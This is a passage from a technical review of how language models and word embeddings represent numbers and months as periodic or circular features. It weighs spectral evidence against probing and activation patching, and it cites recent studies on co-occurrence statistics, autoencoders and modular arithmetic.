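For numbers, this theory explains slow waves better than peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. If two numbers appear together less often the farther apart they are, the power falls steadily from long periods to short ones, as it does for the plain number line. A peak at period 10 requires an additional pattern, such as numbers 10, 20 or 30 apart appearing together more often than numbers 9 or 11 apart. The theory can accommodate this, because C can be any function of distance, but Karkada and colleagues tested it on months, years and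 places. Tokenization can also add periods. Gemma 2 2B's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, and the model's activations are similar for years that share their last digits, such as 1735 and 1835.

A linear probe that predicts rough size well doesn't prove that the model has a separate magnitude direction. A straight line over a limited range can be written as a sum of sine waves, so a probe can approximate a number or a year by weighting the waves. If the range covers one full period of the slowest wave, that wave's sine alone gives an R² of 0.61, the five slowest sines give 0.89 and the ten slowest give 0.94.

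Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in order on a circle after researchers deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics. The time of year also affects how much of the vocabulary is used, and seasonal words such as "ski" occur near some months more than others. Adding ten seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the order, while adding the words "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

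The assumption behind this derivation is only roughly true of real text. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the theory to other symmetries and tested it for the months on 17 million tokens of Wikipedia. The distance between two months alone explained 87% of the variation in how strongly they co-occur. The embeddings' first four directions matched the predicted waves with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 with the months shuffled. The theory describes word embeddings, whose training depends only on pairs of words, but a language model also adapts to context. In Gemma, when a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the circle became rounder from layer to layer.

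### Circles from correlation and circles from calculation

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue that limited space also plays a part. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, on lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text. The network has only 1,000 dimensions, so the words have to share directions, and the presence of one word changes the scores of others. This interference, which earlier accounts treated as noise, can help when words are correlated. For example, a text that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas, so the network can place their vectors so that the presence of one word raises the score of the other.

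The months also formed a circle in this network, but only when its dimensions were limited. With more dimensions, the months' representations became closer to perpendicular and the circle disappeared. The Roman numerals from I to X kept an ordered arrangement at network sizes where the months had already lost theirs.

Correlation can't explain the circles in networks trained on modular addition, where each pair of numbers occurs only once. Prieto and colleagues call these value-coding features, because the network stores the sine and cosine to calculate with them. One such network still answered 94% of questions correctly when they kept only the sine and cosine directions in its embeddings, but 3% when they removed only those directions.

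The number embeddings of a language model could have circles for both reasons, since ordinary text contains sums as well as correlations between numbers. The two causes are hard to tell apart in a finished model, and Prieto and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

### Earlier findings that rest on spectra alone

These results weaken several earlier conclusions. The peaks in the embeddings of RoBERTa and Phi-2 may mean no more than the LSTM's do. The 63 strongest frequencies that Štefánik and colleagues found in every model may partly reflect similarities in how often each number appears in the models' training texts. This doesn't affect their probes, which recovered exact numbers.

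Frozen pre-trained embeddings helped GPT-2-small learn addition, but a spectrum can't show why. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of their transformers on six- and nine-digit addition, one trained on the original text and the other on text with random numbers. The two models' spectra had the same peaks, but the first model learned much faster. This may be because of its code for last digits, though it could also have learned other things about numbers, such as their size.

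GPT-2-XL's embeddings pass the stricter test, with probe scores of 99.8 for T = 2, 98.4 for T = 5 and 99.4 for T = 10, so in that model the peaks do accompany a usable code. Good probe scores still need careful interpretation. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports successful probes in 89% of the arithmetic cases it examined, but the directions for most pairs of quantities overlapped more than expected by chance, partly because many of the quantities depend on the same digits.

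A spectrum can also miss structure because it takes numbers in the order 0, 1, 2 and so on, which is not always the order a network uses. For multiplication mod 7, the natural order is 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, where multiplying by 3 always moves one step along. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) found no clear pattern in the ordinary spectrum of a transformer trained on multiplication, but a few strong frequencies once the numbers were in an order suited to the task. The flat spectrum of OLMo 2 32B, which adds accurately, is therefore weak evidence that the model has no regular code for numbers.

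These problems affect experiments that change activations much less. Fu and colleagues cite Nanda's and Zhou's groups as examples of inferring too much from spectra, but both groups also removed periodic components from their models. We would not expect the resulting errors, such as GPT-2-XL's misses by multiples of 10, if the spectral peaks were only inherited from token frequencies. The evidence for GPT-J's helix also comes largely from patching, although a spectrum helped to choose the helix's periods. The evidence for base-ten circles in Llama 3.1 8B's answers about months comes largely from patching and steering.

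*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence in small models trained on modular addition and subtraction. It uses a spectrum to select five waves in the MLP's activations. Keeping only those waves and the average activation preserved the models' performance, and the models needed the waves to solve the task.
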